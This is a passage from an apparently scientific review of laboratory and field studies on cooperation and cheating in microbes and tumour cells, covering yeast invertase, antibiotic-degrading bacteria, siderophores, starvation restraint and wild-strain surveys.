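The private share matters as much as the cost. At a cost of 0.004, doubling the share from 1 to 2 percent raises the equilibrium from 31 to 72 percent producers, and raising it to 3 percent eliminates non-producers. An experimenter would have to measure the cost and the share to within a fraction of a percentage point to predict the level of cooperation.

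The model also predicts that if an experimenter adds glucose, the growth rate should stay constant until no producers are left. At equilibrium, the growth a producer loses by producing equals the extra growth it gets from its private share. That extra growth depends only on how much glucose both strains can already use. When the experimenter adds glucose, the proportion of producers should therefore fall just enough to keep that total the same.

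A reanalysis of the data supports this. In *Theory of cooperation in a micro-organismal snowdrift game* (2010), Wang and Goldenfeld used the growth rates of Gore's mixed cultures to calculate how much producers gain from their private sugar. At full histidine, the calculated gain varied by only about 1 percent as glucose rose from 0.001 to 0.03 percent of the medium. Such a small variation would be very unlikely if the growth rates had changed much.

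Wang and Goldenfeld also fitted a different model. Non-producers grow at

0.44(g + γf^0.15)^0.15 per hour,

where g is the added glucose in percent, and producers grow at γ times that rate plus a private gain ζ. The fit reproduces the observed shares closely, although the estimates of γ and ζ came from the same cultures. At full histidine, γ is 0.19 and ζ is 0.269, so about four fifths of a producer's growth comes from the private gain. In the model of Gore and colleagues, a producer in the 31 percent mixture would grow only half a percent more slowly without its private sugar. If two such different accounts fit the same mixtures, a good fit says little about why producers persist.

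The alternative model does not predict the proportion of producers any more precisely. With 0.001 percent glucose and full histidine, it predicts 23 percent producers. Moving ζ up or down by one standard deviation, 0.003, changes that to 38 or 14 percent.

The cost and private share in Gore's model do not explain how fast the mixture changes. Raj and Saini mixed equal numbers of producers and non-producers from a closely related pair of strains and grew them on sucrose for one day. Producers fell to 30 percent, so non-producers had doubled about 1.2 more times. On glucose or fructose, the shares stayed even. With a cost of 0.004, the model gives non-producers an advantage of only 0.14 percent in an even mixture, which would have reduced producers from 50 to 49.8 percent. A likely reason for the difference is that the model has a single growth rate for each strain, whereas conditions change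 during the day, with little glucose in a freshly diluted culture and more in a dense one.

### Density and collapse

In *The Prisoner's Dilemma and polymorphism in yeast SUC genes* (2004), Greig and Travisano instead interpreted the game as a prisoner's dilemma whose outcome changes with the social environment. They based this on comparing a producer with an otherwise identical strain that lacked *SUC2*, at several population densities. The non-producer was less fit than the producer in sparse populations and fitter in dense ones. They suggested that selection for cheating explains why yeast strains differ in their invertase genes.

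Varying density alone cannot show which game the cells are playing. An experimenter has to vary the proportion of non-producers while holding density constant, as Gore and colleagues did when they found that rare producers increased. Greig and Travisano's result is compatible with theirs because little shared sugar builds up in a sparse culture, so the sugar that producers keep for themselves matters most, as it does when producers are rare.

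In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics Determines the Fate of Social Microbial Populations*, Sanchez and Gore (2013) let density and the share of producers change together. Each day they diluted every culture 667-fold instead of resetting it to a fixed number of cells. They labelled the two strains with different fluorescent proteins so a machine could count each one. They started 60 cultures at different densities and shares of producers and followed them for five days, or about 50 generations.

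Density and the share of producers formed spirals when plotted against each other, although each seemed to change erratically when plotted separately. When producers were scarce, the culture ran short of simple sugars and its density fell. Producers then did better because they kept a private share of the sugar they made. Sugar became more plentiful and the culture recovered, after which non-producers regained the advantage. The cultures spiralled towards about 8.6 percent producers. This is well below the 30 percent in the earlier experiment, but these cultures had less histidine and a different dilution scheme.

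Some cultures never reached the mixture. If a culture started with too few producers, it died out even though the share of producers was rising. The density models had already suggested that this could happen.

At the mixed equilibrium, the cultures were only about 3 percent less dense than cultures of producers alone, but they contained about one twelfth as many producers. Sanchez and Gore tested how this affected survival by diluting cultures 32,000-fold for one day. All six cultures of producers alone recovered, while all six mixed cultures died out. When they repeated the test with different dilutions, mixed cultures could withstand a shock only about one fifth as large as cultures of producers alone could.

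Mixed cultures also survived a lasting increase in dilution better when it was gradual. After a sudden switch from 667-fold to 1,739-fold daily dilution, one of six mixed cultures survived. All six survived when the experimenters raised the dilution in two steps, with ten days at an intermediate level. Cultures of producers alone survived both treatments. Mixed and pure cultures can therefore have similar densities but differ greatly in resilience.

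### When mixtures yield more

On agar plates, mixed cultures could even outgrow producers. MacLean and colleagues placed 20 drops of yeast on each plate in a regular grid. On some plates, every drop contained the same mixture. On others, each drop held one strain, and they varied the number of producer drops. They compared how much each strain had grown after one round.

In both arrangements, producers did better when they were rarer. According to the fitted curves, the two strains would grow equally well at about 38 percent producers when mixed within drops and 46 percent when separated. Separation helped producers slightly because more of the sugar stayed near them. These equilibria are estimates from one round of growth, and the experimenters did not watch populations settle at them.

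The levels are also far above the 1.7 percent that Gore's model gives for a cost of 0.04. To get 38 to 46 percent at that cost, producers would have to keep about 12 to 14 percent of the sugar. That may be reasonable on agar, where sugar spreads without stirring, but the model also leaves out the ability of MacLean's non-producers to take in sucrose directly and digest it inside the cell. Alone on sucrose plates, they grew at 0.46 doublings an hour, compared with 0.56 for producers.

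After the sugar ran out, mixed plates contained more cells than plates of producers alone. Laurence Hurst, one of the experimenters, told The Scientist in *Cheating yeast help group* that everyone had assumed the world was better off when everyone cooperated. Some threshold games already contradict that assumption, but the yeast result has a different cause. MacLean and colleagues investigated it with a detailed model of the cell's metabolism.

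Yeast grows faster when glucose is abundant but makes fewer cells from each unit of it. A population of producers releases a large burst of glucose and uses it wastefully. Replacing some producers with non-producers makes the burst smaller and longer, so the population grows more on the same amount of sucrose. If there are too few producers, though, much of the sucrose stays undigested, and cells use undigested sucrose inefficiently.

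Two other conditions had to hold in the model. Producers had to wastefully keep making invertase after the sucrose was gone, which they do because they respond to glucose, not sucrose. The two strains also had to be incompletely mixed. If any one of the three conditions was missing, producers alone had the highest yield.

Experiments agreed with two of these predictions. Mixtures had an advantage at an intermediate sucrose level, but it disappeared at 0.01 percent sucrose, where fast growth is hardly wasteful, and in vigorously shaken flasks. The experimenters had no practical way to make yeast respond to sucrose instead of glucose, so they tested that condition only in the model.

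A small change to the snowdrift game shows how easily waste can have this effect. Suppose that two non-producers earn nothing, and write R for what each of two producers earns, S for a producer paired with a non-producer, and T for that non-producer. A mixture then has the highest average payoff if

S + T > 2R.

In the snowdrift game with b = 4 and c = 2, S is 2, T is 4 and R is 3, so 2R equals S + T. Any waste that lowers R therefore makes the average payoff highest in a mixture of producers and nonproducers. If R falls to 2.8, the average payoff peaks at 94 percent producers.

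But selection does not take the population to that peak. With R at 2.8, the population settles at 62.5 percent producers and an average payoff of 2.5, which is still below the 2.8 that a population of only producers would average. The equilibrium can be better than a population of only producers only if R is lower than S, meaning that a producer does better beside a non-producer than beside another producer.

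MacLean's metabolic model predicts that the equilibrium mix of yeast yields more than producers alone, though not as much as the best mixture. MacLean and colleagues accepted that making invertase is hard to call cooperation when extra producers reduce everyone's growth. The higher yield does not explain why producers and non-producers coexist, because selection within each culture would maintain both types even if the mixture lowered the yield.

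### A non-producer that can live alone

The mixture depends on how much non-producers need producers. In *Experimental evolution of yeast shows that public-goods upregulation can evolve despite challenges*, Lindsay, Holder and colleagues (2024) deleted *SUC2* in a different laboratory lineage of yeast. Unlike Gore's non-producers, which grew poorly on sucrose by themselves, these non-producers had active genes for importing sucrose and digesting it internally, so they could grow alone, although more slowly than producers.

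In well-shaken cultures, these non-producers outcompeted producers over one day at every starting share tested, from about 1 to 90 percent producers. Lindsay and colleagues found no significant frequency dependence. Producers grew faster than non-producers when each grew alone but lost whenever they grew together, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Deleting the same gene can therefore create different games in different strains, even in a similar medium.

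Three mixed populations started with about 10 percent producers and went through ten daily transfers, or about 100 generations. Producers fell to about 6 percent and then levelled off. They would have fallen to about 1 percent if the disadvantage measured on the first day had persisted.

All six producer clones that the experimenters isolated had evolved to release more invertase than their ancestor and to compete better against the original non-producers on sucrose. Three came from populations that had never contained non-producers, so the change was probably an adaptation to sucrose rather than a specific defence against free-riding.

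Lindsay and colleagues wanted to find out why making more of a public good helped producers here, when it would normally help free-riders. They gave the ancestral producer a second, permanently active copy of *SUC2*. The engineered strain did as well as non-producers over one day. When non-producers started at 10 percent, their share did not increase over ten transfers.

The experimenters identified two reasons:

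- **Less efficient competitors.** Extra glucose makes all cells use sugar less efficiently, but non-producers lose more of the efficiency advantage they had. At 0.05 percent sucrose, where this effect is weak or absent, the engineered strain was no better against non-producers than the ordinary producer.
- **A larger private share.** Extra glucose makes producers switch on more transporters, so they capture more of the sugar they release. In a strain with only one transporter gene, making more invertase was a disadvantage.

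It is less certain that the evolved populations had reached a mixed equilibrium. The producers' share showed no significant trend after the fourth transfer, but there were only three populations, and all started near 10 percent, so none approached 6 percent from below. The engineered strain's tie with non-producers is not evidence of a stable mixture either, because two equally fit strains can coexist for a time without any force that restores their shares. Starting the evolved strains at 1, 10 and 50 percent would distinguish a stable mixture from temporary coexistence.

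### Mixtures that evolve

A mixture like Gore's can also change over longer runs. Raj and Saini kept six mixed populations on sucrose for 200 generations, using strains from the same laboratory lineage as Gore's. Producers rose from about 30 percent after the first day to about 70 percent at the end, and their share increased in all six populations.

Evolved producers competed better than their ancestors, but evolved non-producers did not. When mixed in equal numbers with ancestral non-producers, evolved producers still made up about 50 percent of the population after a day, compared with 30 percent for ancestral producers. Producers that had evolved alone improved by about the same amount as those that had evolved with non-producers, as in Lindsay's experiment.

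In every population, producers had gained extra copies of DNA regions containing genes for sugar transporters. Three populations also had extra copies of *SUC2*. Raj and Saini concluded that producers had probably increased their private share, though they inferred this from the genomes and did not measure how much sugar the cells captured. The size of the change is plausible because, in Gore's model, keeping 2 percent of the sugar instead of 1 percent moves the equilibrium from about 30 to about 70 percent.

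The 30 percent mixture is thus an equilibrium between two particular strains and lasts only as long as those strains stay the same. An experiment of a few dozen generations can show that each type invades the other, but not how much cooperation will remain once both have adapted. Even 200 generations may be too few, since the share of producers could still have been rising when the run ended.

The engineered non-producers lacked *SUC2* altogether, so the two types could never merge into one with intermediate production. But intermediate levels are possible, because producers repeatedly evolved to make different amounts of invertase. A stricter test would be to start with a single strain in which mutations can raise or lower invertase production, and check whether it splits into high and low producers.

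Using strains that occur together in nature would also help. *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast* (Bozdag and Greig, 2014) found that all 110 wild strains it tested made invertase, so it is doubtful that non-producers live alongside producers in the wild.

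## Laboratory tests in bacteria, fungi and tumour cells

In the yeast experiments, producers and non-producers of invertase could each increase when rare. Bacteria that break down antibiotics show the same pattern at least as clearly. But bacteria that stop making an iron-scavenging molecule usually gain on producers, whether the non-producers are rare or common. Among tumour cells, producers increase only if enough are present at the start.

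### Bacteria that break down antibiotics

Some bacteria make β-lactamase, an enzyme that destroys penicillin and related antibiotics such as ampicillin. Making the enzyme slows their growth, but it also clears the antibiotic from the surroundings, a public good that lets neighbours without the enzyme survive. In *E. coli*, the enzyme stays mostly between the cell's inner and outer membranes, where it destroys the antibiotic that enters. Producers therefore keep some of the protection for themselves and continue growing at doses that kill other cells.

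In *Bacterial cheating drives the population dynamics of cooperative antibiotic resistance plasmids*, Yurtsev, Chao and colleagues (2013) mixed resistant and sensitive *E. coli* in liquid containing 50 times as much ampicillin as sensitive cells can withstand alone. Each day they diluted the culture 100-fold into fresh medium with the same dose. When resistant cells started out common, their share fell over several days to about 25 percent. When they started below that level, their share jumped to about 95 percent and then fell to the same 25 percent.

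The mixture therefore passes both main tests. Each type increases when rare, and the share of resistant cells settles at the same value whether it starts above or below it, in a culture too well mixed for relatives to stay together. The jump to 95 percent departs from the replicator equation, in which the share approaches equilibrium smoothly. The share jumps because a few resistant cells take a long time to clear the antibiotic, which meanwhile kills most of the sensitive cells.

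The share of resistant cells also changed with the benefit as expected, rising in proportion to the dose of ampicillin and falling in proportion to the starting density of cells, because clearing a given amount of antibiotic takes a given number of resistant cells. This held over a hundredfold range of doses. Tazobactam, which blocks β-lactamase, raised the resistant share, in some cultures to 100 percent. Without any antibiotic, sensitive cells grew about 15 percent faster than resistant ones. Coexistence therefore depended on the antibiotic and its removal, not on a difference in diet.

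Unlike in yeast, the equilibrium share hardly depends on the cost of cooperating. A simplified version of the model that Yurtsev and colleagues used shows why. Resistant cells grow at a rate of 1.1 per hour throughout. Sensitive cells die at a rate of 2.8 per hour while the antibiotic lasts and grow at about 1.27 per hour afterwards. If the antibiotic lasts for a time τ and growth stops at time T, both types multiply equally when

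1.1T = 1.27(T − τ) − 2.8τ, or τ = 0.042T.

Resistant cells take about 4.2 hours to multiply 100-fold, so τ is about 10 minutes. Both types first spend about an hour adjusting to the fresh medium, neither growing nor dying. If the enzyme already works during that hour, resistant cells have about 70 minutes to clear the antibiotic. Doubling the cost of resistance would extend that time to about 85 minutes, so slightly fewer resistant cells would be enough, and their share would fall from 25 to about 21 percent. In the yeast model, doubling the cost could more than halve the share of producers.

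A smaller genetic difference can also maintain a mixture. In *Density-dependent feedback limits the spread of beta-lactamase mutants*, Ruelens, de Ridder and colleagues (2025) used two *E. coli* strains whose β-lactamase enzymes differ by two mutations. One strain tolerates about 4,000 times as much of the antibiotic cefotaxime as the other. They started cultures with 10, 50 or 90 percent of the more resistant strain, at three antibiotic doses and four food levels, with eight cultures for each combination.

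After five daily transfers, cultures at the two lower doses had converged on about 21 percent resistant. At the highest dose, the average final share of resistant cells ranged from 92 percent with the least food to 43 percent with the most. More food gave denser cultures, which cleared the antibiotic faster.

The highest dose produced exceptions. In cultures that had little food and started with 10 percent resistant cells, the resistant share overshot the equilibrium so far that the susceptible strain died out. A population can therefore lose one type even though a mixed equilibrium exists, because one day's killing can carry it far past the equilibrium.

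Ruelens and colleagues measured growth rates of 0.190 per hour for the susceptible strain and 0.185 for the resistant one. The uncertainties were about 0.002 and 0.003, so these measurements alone barely establish that resistance reduces fitness. Better evidence is that the resistant strain's share fell when it started high.

Fernandes Martins, Guardiola-Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative antibiotic response in coupled biofilm and planktonic E. faecalis communities*, compared cells of *Enterococcus faecalis*, a common cause of hospital infections, in a surface film and in the liquid above it. The cultures started with between 1 and 50 percent resistant cells. After 24 hours with ampicillin, the resistant share had risen where it started low but not where it started high. The film and the liquid had the same composition, and resistant and sensitive cells were randomly arranged within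 the film, although spatial models suggest that a mixture like this might disappear on a surface.

The surface made no difference here, perhaps because the antibiotic level evened out across the dish. But a single day of growth can only suggest where an equilibrium lies. Yurtsev and colleagues' estimates from one day of growth were slightly higher than the share their cultures eventually reached.

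The private share also affects whether a population survives a higher antibiotic dose. Smith, Doiron and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Public and Private Benefit of an Impure Public Good*, using simulations and bacteria that make β-lactamase. When the private benefit was large relative to the public one, cooperators survived doses at which they could no longer protect the cheaters. When it was small, cheaters survived up to high doses, but a slight further increase wiped out both types. Populations that started with an intermediate share of cooperators were the most likely to collapse, because the two types died out at nearly the same dose.

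### Iron scavengers and frequency dependence without a mixture

The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* secretes siderophores, molecules that bind scarce iron so that cells can take it up. Any nearby cell with the right receptor can use them. In *Frequency Dependence and Cooperation*, Ross-Gillespie, Gardner and colleagues (2007) grew producers of one siderophore, pyoverdine, in competition with non-producers in shaken liquid for 24 hours. They used three pairs of strains. The starting mixtures ranged from one non-producer per 1,000 producers to 100 non-producers per producer. There were six cultures of each mixture.

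In all three pairs, the relative fitness of non-producers fell as they became more common. Relative fitness here is the factor by which the ratio of non-producers to producers changes during the experiment, so non-producers gain whenever it is above 1. In the pair whose non-producer had arisen by spontaneous mutation, the fitted curve was

relative fitness = 2.27x^(−0.176),

where x is the starting share of non-producers. Relative fitness was about 7.7 when one cell in 1,000 was a non-producer and still about 2.3 when 99 percent were. Non-producers gained less when they were common, but they never stopped gaining. If this continued, they would take over.

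Ross-Gillespie and colleagues explained the pattern by the length of time the culture grows. Suppose that producers grow at a rate of 1, non-producers at 1 + b, and growth stops after a time T. The relative fitness of non-producers is then

e^(bT).

Cultures with more producers obtain more iron and grow for longer, so T is larger. If non-producers' advantage per unit of time, b, is 0.2 in both cultures, their relative fitness is 7.4 when growth lasts 10 units of time and 2.2 when it lasts 4, because the advantage accumulates for longer in the first. Because b is positive, relative fitness cannot fall below 1, so this mechanism cannot maintain a mixture.

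Two observations support the explanation. Cultures dominated by non-producers reached only about a tenth of the density of those dominated by producers. When the experimenters stopped some cultures after 6 hours instead of 24, they found no significant frequency dependence.

One of the three pairs behaved differently. Its non-producers, when common, were less fit than the producers, so each type might have been able to invade the other. But this non-producer came from ultraviolet treatment of a strain that already could not make the amino acid methionine, so it may have differed from the producer in more than pyoverdine production. The other two pairs are therefore better evidence about pyoverdine itself.

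Another model in the same paper shows what was missing from the shaken cultures. Suppose that making the siderophore halves a cell's growth, that growth is otherwise proportional to the siderophore available, and that producers keep a private share r. If q is the share of producers, the growth rates are

producers: ½[r + (1 − r)q],

non-producers: (1 − r)q.

Producers and non-producers do equally well when the fraction of producers is q = r/(1 − r), where r is the private share of the benefit, and this mixture is stable. With a private share of 25 percent, a third of the cells are producers. With no private share, the equilibrium has no producers, because non-producers always outcompete them. This fits the contrast with the antibiotic experiments, where resistant cells kept much of the protection for themselves.

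Later siderophore experiments mostly agree. *Resource supply and the evolution of public-goods cooperation in bacteria* (2008) reports that a richer food supply raised the relative fitness of producers, but never above that of non-producers. *Resource heterogeneity and the evolution of public goods cooperation* (2020) reports the same result for three media over 48 hours.

Sexton and Schuster (2017), in *Nutrient limitation determines the fitness of cheaters in bacterial siderophore cooperation*, found that making pyoverdine lowers fitness only when cells are short of carbon or nitrogen, which they need to build it. Non-producers became a large share of the population when carbon was scarce but not when phosphorus was. If producers persist in nature, a lack of phosphorus could explain it as well as a mixed equilibrium could.

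Ross-Gillespie and colleagues counted at least 12 studies, covering seven microbial species, in which cheats did better when rare. Their own results show that this pattern can occur without a mixed equilibrium.

### Restraint in starving bacteria

Bacteria can also cooperate by limiting their growth. When food runs low, normal *E. coli* stop multiplying and put their resources into survival, a change that depends on the gene *rpoS*. Mutants in which this gene works poorly keep growing. Hol, Galajda and colleagues (2013) found in *Spatial Structure Facilitates Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* that cultures of these mutants were denser than normal cultures after one day but had lost many more living cells by day four. They therefore regarded normal cells as cooperators and mutants as cheaters.

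The researchers followed mixed cultures in shaken flasks for about a week without adding food. Mutants initially made up 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the cells, with three flasks for each percentage. To identify the type of game, the researchers estimated whether a mutant would outgrow normal cells when mutants were very rare and when nearly every cell was a mutant.

The game changed as the flasks ran out of food:

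- **Day 1:** Whichever type was more common tended to gain, as in a stag hunt.
- **Day 2:** Mutants gained at every starting share, as in a prisoner's dilemma.
- **Days 3 and 4:** Mutants gained where they had started rare but held steady where they had started common, on the border of a snowdrift game.
- **Day 5 onwards:** Mutants again gained everywhere.

A researcher who sampled only on day 3 or 4 might have reported a snowdrift game, although cooperators were dying out. The classification also relies on extrapolation, since no flask started with fewer than 10 percent of either type.

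Hol and colleagues then put equal numbers of both types into silicon chips, each with 85 tiny connected chambers. The share of mutants fluctuated around one half in 20 chips observed for up to five and a half days. The same happened in chips with one long chamber, where cells formed clumps by themselves. Hol and colleagues concluded that spatial structure stabilises coexistence.

Their own analysis supports a weaker conclusion. When they grouped the 1,700 chambers by share of mutants, the share within each group hardly changed, so neither type had an advantage at any share. Two equally fit types can stay near their starting shares, here one half each, without being at a mixed equilibrium. Starting some chips with 10 percent mutants and others with 90 percent would show whether the shares converge.

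The chips show that cheaters can lose their advantage when cells live in a structured habitat. This could preserve cooperation for a while, but it would not restore cooperators once they had become rare.

### Rice blast and settling yeast

The fungus *Magnaporthe oryzae* causes rice blast, a destructive crop disease. It secretes invertase, as baker's yeast does, to split the sucrose in the plant. In *Harbouring public good mutants within a pathogen population can increase both fitness and virulence*, Lindsay, Kershaw and colleagues (2016) deleted the main invertase gene and grew the resulting non-producer in competition with the normal fungus.

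Non-producers did better at every starting share in cultures with little spatial structure, but in more structured cultures producers did better when they were rare, which would allow a mixture. Structure seems to matter because it keeps some of the sugar near the cells that released it. The experimenters cautioned that their fitness measure assumes a constant difference between the two types during growth, so the share at which they appear equally fit may not be a long-term equilibrium.

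On rice plants, non-producers had a relative fitness of 2.1 when they made up 20 percent of the mixture. They can therefore spread at that share, but testing for coexistence would also require infections in which producers start out rare. The same mixture produced more spores and larger wounds on the leaves than producers alone, which Lindsay and colleagues attribute to interference between several cooperative traits. A higher yield does not explain why both types would persist, here or in the mixed yeast cultures that outgrew producers.

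The shared good can also be physical. In the yeast *Kluyveromyces lactis*, one strain forms "snowflake" clusters that sink quickly but grow slowly. Cells of another strain stay single, grow faster and sink quickly only if they attach to a cluster. Zorrilla González and Travisano (2026), in *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis*, started cultures with equal volumes of the two strains. Each day they let a sample settle for seven minutes and used only the bottom to start the next culture. To change how often single cells met clusters, they let some cultures settle at full density and others after dilution to 75, 50 or 25 percent.

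Over 15 transfers, or about 60 generations, single cells declined relative to clusters at every density, but more slowly in dense cultures, where they attached to clusters more often. Zorrilla González and Travisano fitted curves to these declines and used the level at which each curve flattened as a projected equilibrium. They compare the interaction to a snowdrift game, but describe the projections as heuristic summaries of short-term trends.

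The case for a mixed equilibrium here is weak. The formula for the curves includes a final level, so any projected coexistence depends partly on the choice of formula. Straight lines on a logarithmic scale also fitted the ratios well, and a decline of that kind continues until single cells are gone. The experiment varied density but not the starting share, so it did not test whether single cells increase when rare. It does show that free-riders benefit less when they rarely meet cooperators.

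### Tumour cells that share a growth factor

Cells in a tumour compete, but they also release growth factors that their neighbours can use. Archetti, Ferraro and Christofori (2015), in *Heterogeneity for IGF-II production maintained by public goods dynamics*, studied one of these, insulin-like growth factor II (IGF-II), in cells from pancreatic tumours of mice. The cells that produced IGF-II came from mice with a working gene for it, and the non-producers came from mice without one.

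When grown alone, cells that did not produce IGF-II grew more slowly than producers. When the experimenters supplied plenty of IGF-II, non-producers grew faster than producers, which suggests that producing it slows growth. Non-producers also grew faster in liquid taken from producers' cultures, so both types could benefit from what producers released. Their growth followed an S-shaped curve as the concentration of IGF-II rose, the shape that Archetti and Scheuring had argued would be common.

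The experimenters mixed cells that produce IGF-II with cells that don't, at various starting shares, and varied the amount of serum, a blood product that contains nutrients and growth factors. With more serum, the cells' own IGF-II should matter less. Producers declined rapidly in 10 percent serum and increased at low serum levels. At intermediate levels the two types coexisted, although producers died out in some of the cultures where they were rare at the start.

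Measurements of growth over five days showed a similar pattern. At the lower serum levels, the producers' share fell when they were very rare or very common and rose in between. More serum lowered the apparent stable share of producers and raised the minimum share from which they could spread. Adding IGF-II directly had a similar effect, as expected if the growth factor maintains the mixture.

These cells fail the usual test of reciprocal invasion, but they behave as the models predict for a good that requires several contributors. Mixed cultures also grew fastest at intermediate shares of producers, which can happen when the benefit follows an S-shaped curve.

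The two cell lines came from different animals and may differ in more than IGF-II. Changing the serum also alters more than the ratio of cost to benefit, because serum contains many other substances.

The model's predictions also depend on how many cells share the growth factor. Kimmel and colleagues, who fitted their own model to the results, noted that nobody had measured this number in these experiments. With 30 cells, as in one of Archetti's examples, producers could lose up to roughly a tenth of the maximum benefit and still persist, but with 300 cells they could lose only about a hundredth. Kimmel's model could reproduce both the stable mixture and the starting threshold, but this is only modest support because the group size is unknown.

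### Identical cells that behave differently

All the experiments so far used strains with different genes. Genetically identical cells can also behave differently in the same surroundings, as they would under a mixed strategy. Charlebois and Balázsi (2016), in *Frequency-dependent selection*, write that biologists have usually attributed such variation to bet-hedging instead. In bet-hedging, a clone keeps some cells in a state that is a disadvantage now but would help if conditions suddenly changed, such as a dormant state that survives antibiotics. A third possibility is division of labour, in which some cells do a job that lowers their own fitness but benefits their identical neighbours.

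| | Mixed strategy | Bet-hedging | Division of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why behaviour varies | Each behaviour does better when rare | Future conditions are uncertain | Some cells do a job that helps the clone |
| Do cells that always behave one way and cells that always behave the other way invade each other? | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| Are the two behaviours equally fit at the stable mixture? | Yes | Not at any one time | Not necessarily |
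| Does the mixture maximise the clone's growth? | Usually not | Yes, over the long run | It can |

Healey, Axelrod and Gore (2016), in *Negative frequency-dependent interactions can underlie phenotypic heterogeneity in a clonal microbial population*, studied how baker's yeast switches between two sugars. Yeast prefers glucose but can use galactose by switching on the *GAL* genes. When both sugars are present, some cells in a clone switch these genes on and others do not. The experimenters engineered one strain that kept the genes on and another that kept them off, and mixed the two at 60 different starting proportions.

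Each strain increased when rare, and the strains were equally fit when about 40 percent of the cells had the genes on. More galactose raised this equilibrium share and more glucose lowered it. Populations with a higher share of "on" cells than the equilibrium mixture grew faster, which counts against both bet-hedging and a division of labour that maximises growth. Rare strains still had an advantage when the experimenters renewed the medium every three hours, so the advantage did not depend on the sugars running out.

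Neither engineered strain could invade normal yeast, which follows the mixed strategy. As normal cells became common, their advantage over "off" cells shrank towards zero, as theory predicts, but their advantage over "on" cells stayed roughly constant. Healey and colleagues suggest that the engineered "on" strain switched its genes on more strongly than normal cells do, and so lost more fitness.

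Both engineered strains then evolved for 250 generations, with eight populations of each strain in each of three sugar conditions. With both sugars present, all 16 populations came to contain "on" and "off" cells. In the eight that began with the "off" strain, always-on mutants appeared and coexisted with their ancestors. The eight that began with the "on" strain consisted mostly of cells that could switch between the two states. Neither sugar alone produced such a mixture.

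The same environment produced a polymorphism from one starting strain and a mixed strategy from the other. This fits Taylor and Jonker's mathematics, which does not distinguish between the two. It is hard to explain by bet-hedging, which would not keep two fixed types together. Nobody yet knows why each strain evolved the same way all eight times.

But this is not cooperation, because a cell that switches on its *GAL* genes bears the burden of gaining access to galactose that it then uses itself. Rare types do better because fewer cells compete for their food, which fits the rival explanation that types coexist by using different resources. The experiment shows that selection can maintain mixed strategies in microbes, but not that selection has done so for a public good.

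The gut bacterium *Salmonella* Typhimurium is a closer match. Some cells in a clone make a virulence apparatus that inflames the host's gut, which helps *Salmonella* outcompete the resident bacteria. These cells grow more slowly than genetically identical cells without the apparatus, which also benefit from the inflammation. Diard and colleagues (2013), in *Stabilization of cooperative virulence by the expression of an avirulent phenotype*, found that mutants that no longer cause inflammation arose during infections and gradually became more common. In a strain engineered to have fewer of the faster-growing cells, such mutants spread sooner, inflammation ended early and the host cleared the infection.

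The fast-growing cells protect virulence by reducing the clone's growth disadvantage against the mutants. If a share q of the clone is virulent and those cells grow a fraction s more slowly than the rest, the whole clone grows about a fraction qs more slowly than the mutants. When s is 0.4, the disadvantage is 12 percent if 30 percent of the cells are virulent and 36 percent if 90 percent are.

This slows the mutants' spread but does not stop it, so the normal strain is not evolutionarily stable within one host. Division of labour describes the two kinds of cell better than a mixed strategy does, because a mixed strategy requires equal payoffs and the cells grow at different rates. The virulent cells give up growth, and the benefit goes largely to cells with the same genes, which is kin selection. For virulence to persist in the long term, bacteria from inflamed guts would probably have to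 infect more new hosts than the mutants do.

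## Surveys of wild microbes and their genomes

A mixed equilibrium can exist in nature only where cooperators and non-cooperators live together. Biologists can check for this by collecting wild microbes and testing which strains make the public good. Where they find both types, the strains' DNA gives some evidence of how the types arose and how long both have been there.

### Invertase in wild yeast

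All 110 wild yeast strains that Bozdag and Greig tested made invertase, although yeast produced some of the clearest laboratory mixtures of strains that make it and strains that do not. Eighty were *Saccharomyces paradoxus*, a close relative of baker's yeast that people do not use in fermentation; 65 of these came from oak trees and 15 from maples. The other 30 were baker's yeast from apparently natural places, half of them from primeval forests in China. Every wild strain made more invertase than the laboratory strain used as the "cooperator" in many experiments.

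The oak strains are the most informative because so many came from one kind of habitat. If 10 percent of oak yeasts were non-producers, a survey of 65 independent samples would miss them only about once in 1,000 times. Such a survey would almost certainly detect a mixture like the one Gore and colleagues found in the laboratory, with 70 percent non-producers, but it would miss a share of 1 percent about half the time.

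An earlier survey by Naumov found 11 non-producers among 91 strains of baker's yeast, and several biologists, including Greig, took such variation as a sign of cheating in nature. Alternatively, yeast populations may have adapted to different amounts of sucrose. If non-producers live by free-riding, they need producers nearby, so strains from the same habitat should differ. If populations have adapted locally, strains from the same habitat should be alike, and differences should appear between habitats with more and less sucrose.

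Naumov's strains mostly fit local adaptation. Five of the non-producers came from olive processing and two from human faeces, both low in sucrose. All ten strains with several invertase genes came from sugary sources or from fermentations with added sucrose. However, two non-producers came from wine, which also yielded many producers, as expected if non-producers free-ride on producers. People have moved and crossed baker's yeasts for so long that a strain may not have evolved where it was collected. Bozdag and Greig therefore concentrated on *S. paradoxus*, whose populations rarely mix.

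Only three of Bozdag and Greig's wild strains had extra invertase genes. All three came from the nectar of the Bertram palm in Malaysia. This nectar is about 10 percent sucrose. Greig and Travisano had suggested that such extra copies were silent backups that would let a cheat resume production when it had no producers left to exploit. To test this, Bozdag and Greig deleted the main gene, *SUC2*, from the three nectar strains and two domesticated ones. Invertase production fell by 64 percent on average but stayed above that of the laboratory producer, so the extra copies were active.

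The survey provides stronger evidence against free-riding on oaks than for local adaptation. The three nectar strains are nearly identical and probably inherited their extra genes from one ancestor, so they count as little more than one observation. Bozdag and Greig concede that chance could explain the pattern. They would have preferred to compare many strains from each of two natural habitats that differ in sucrose, but no such collection existed. Strains with a single invertase gene also varied in how much invertase they made, so low producers could still exploit high producers even if no strain had lost the gene.

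Bozdag and Greig also argue that a trait is cooperative only if it evolved because it benefits others. Squirrels bury nuts that other animals steal, for example, but that does not make burying nuts cooperative. By this definition, even a wild population full of non-producers would not show that producing invertase is cooperative. But a mixed equilibrium does not depend on why the trait evolved.

### Iron scavengers in the sea, soil and ponds

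Bacteria that do not make siderophores, the molecules that scavenge iron, are much easier to find in the wild. Cordero, Ventouras and colleagues (2012), in *Public good dynamics drive evolution of iron acquisition strategies*, studied marine bacteria of the family Vibrionaceae. Within groups of closely related strains, some made siderophores, while others had lost the genes for making them but kept the genes for taking them up. The non-producers grew poorly when iron was scarce, and adding siderophores improved their growth.

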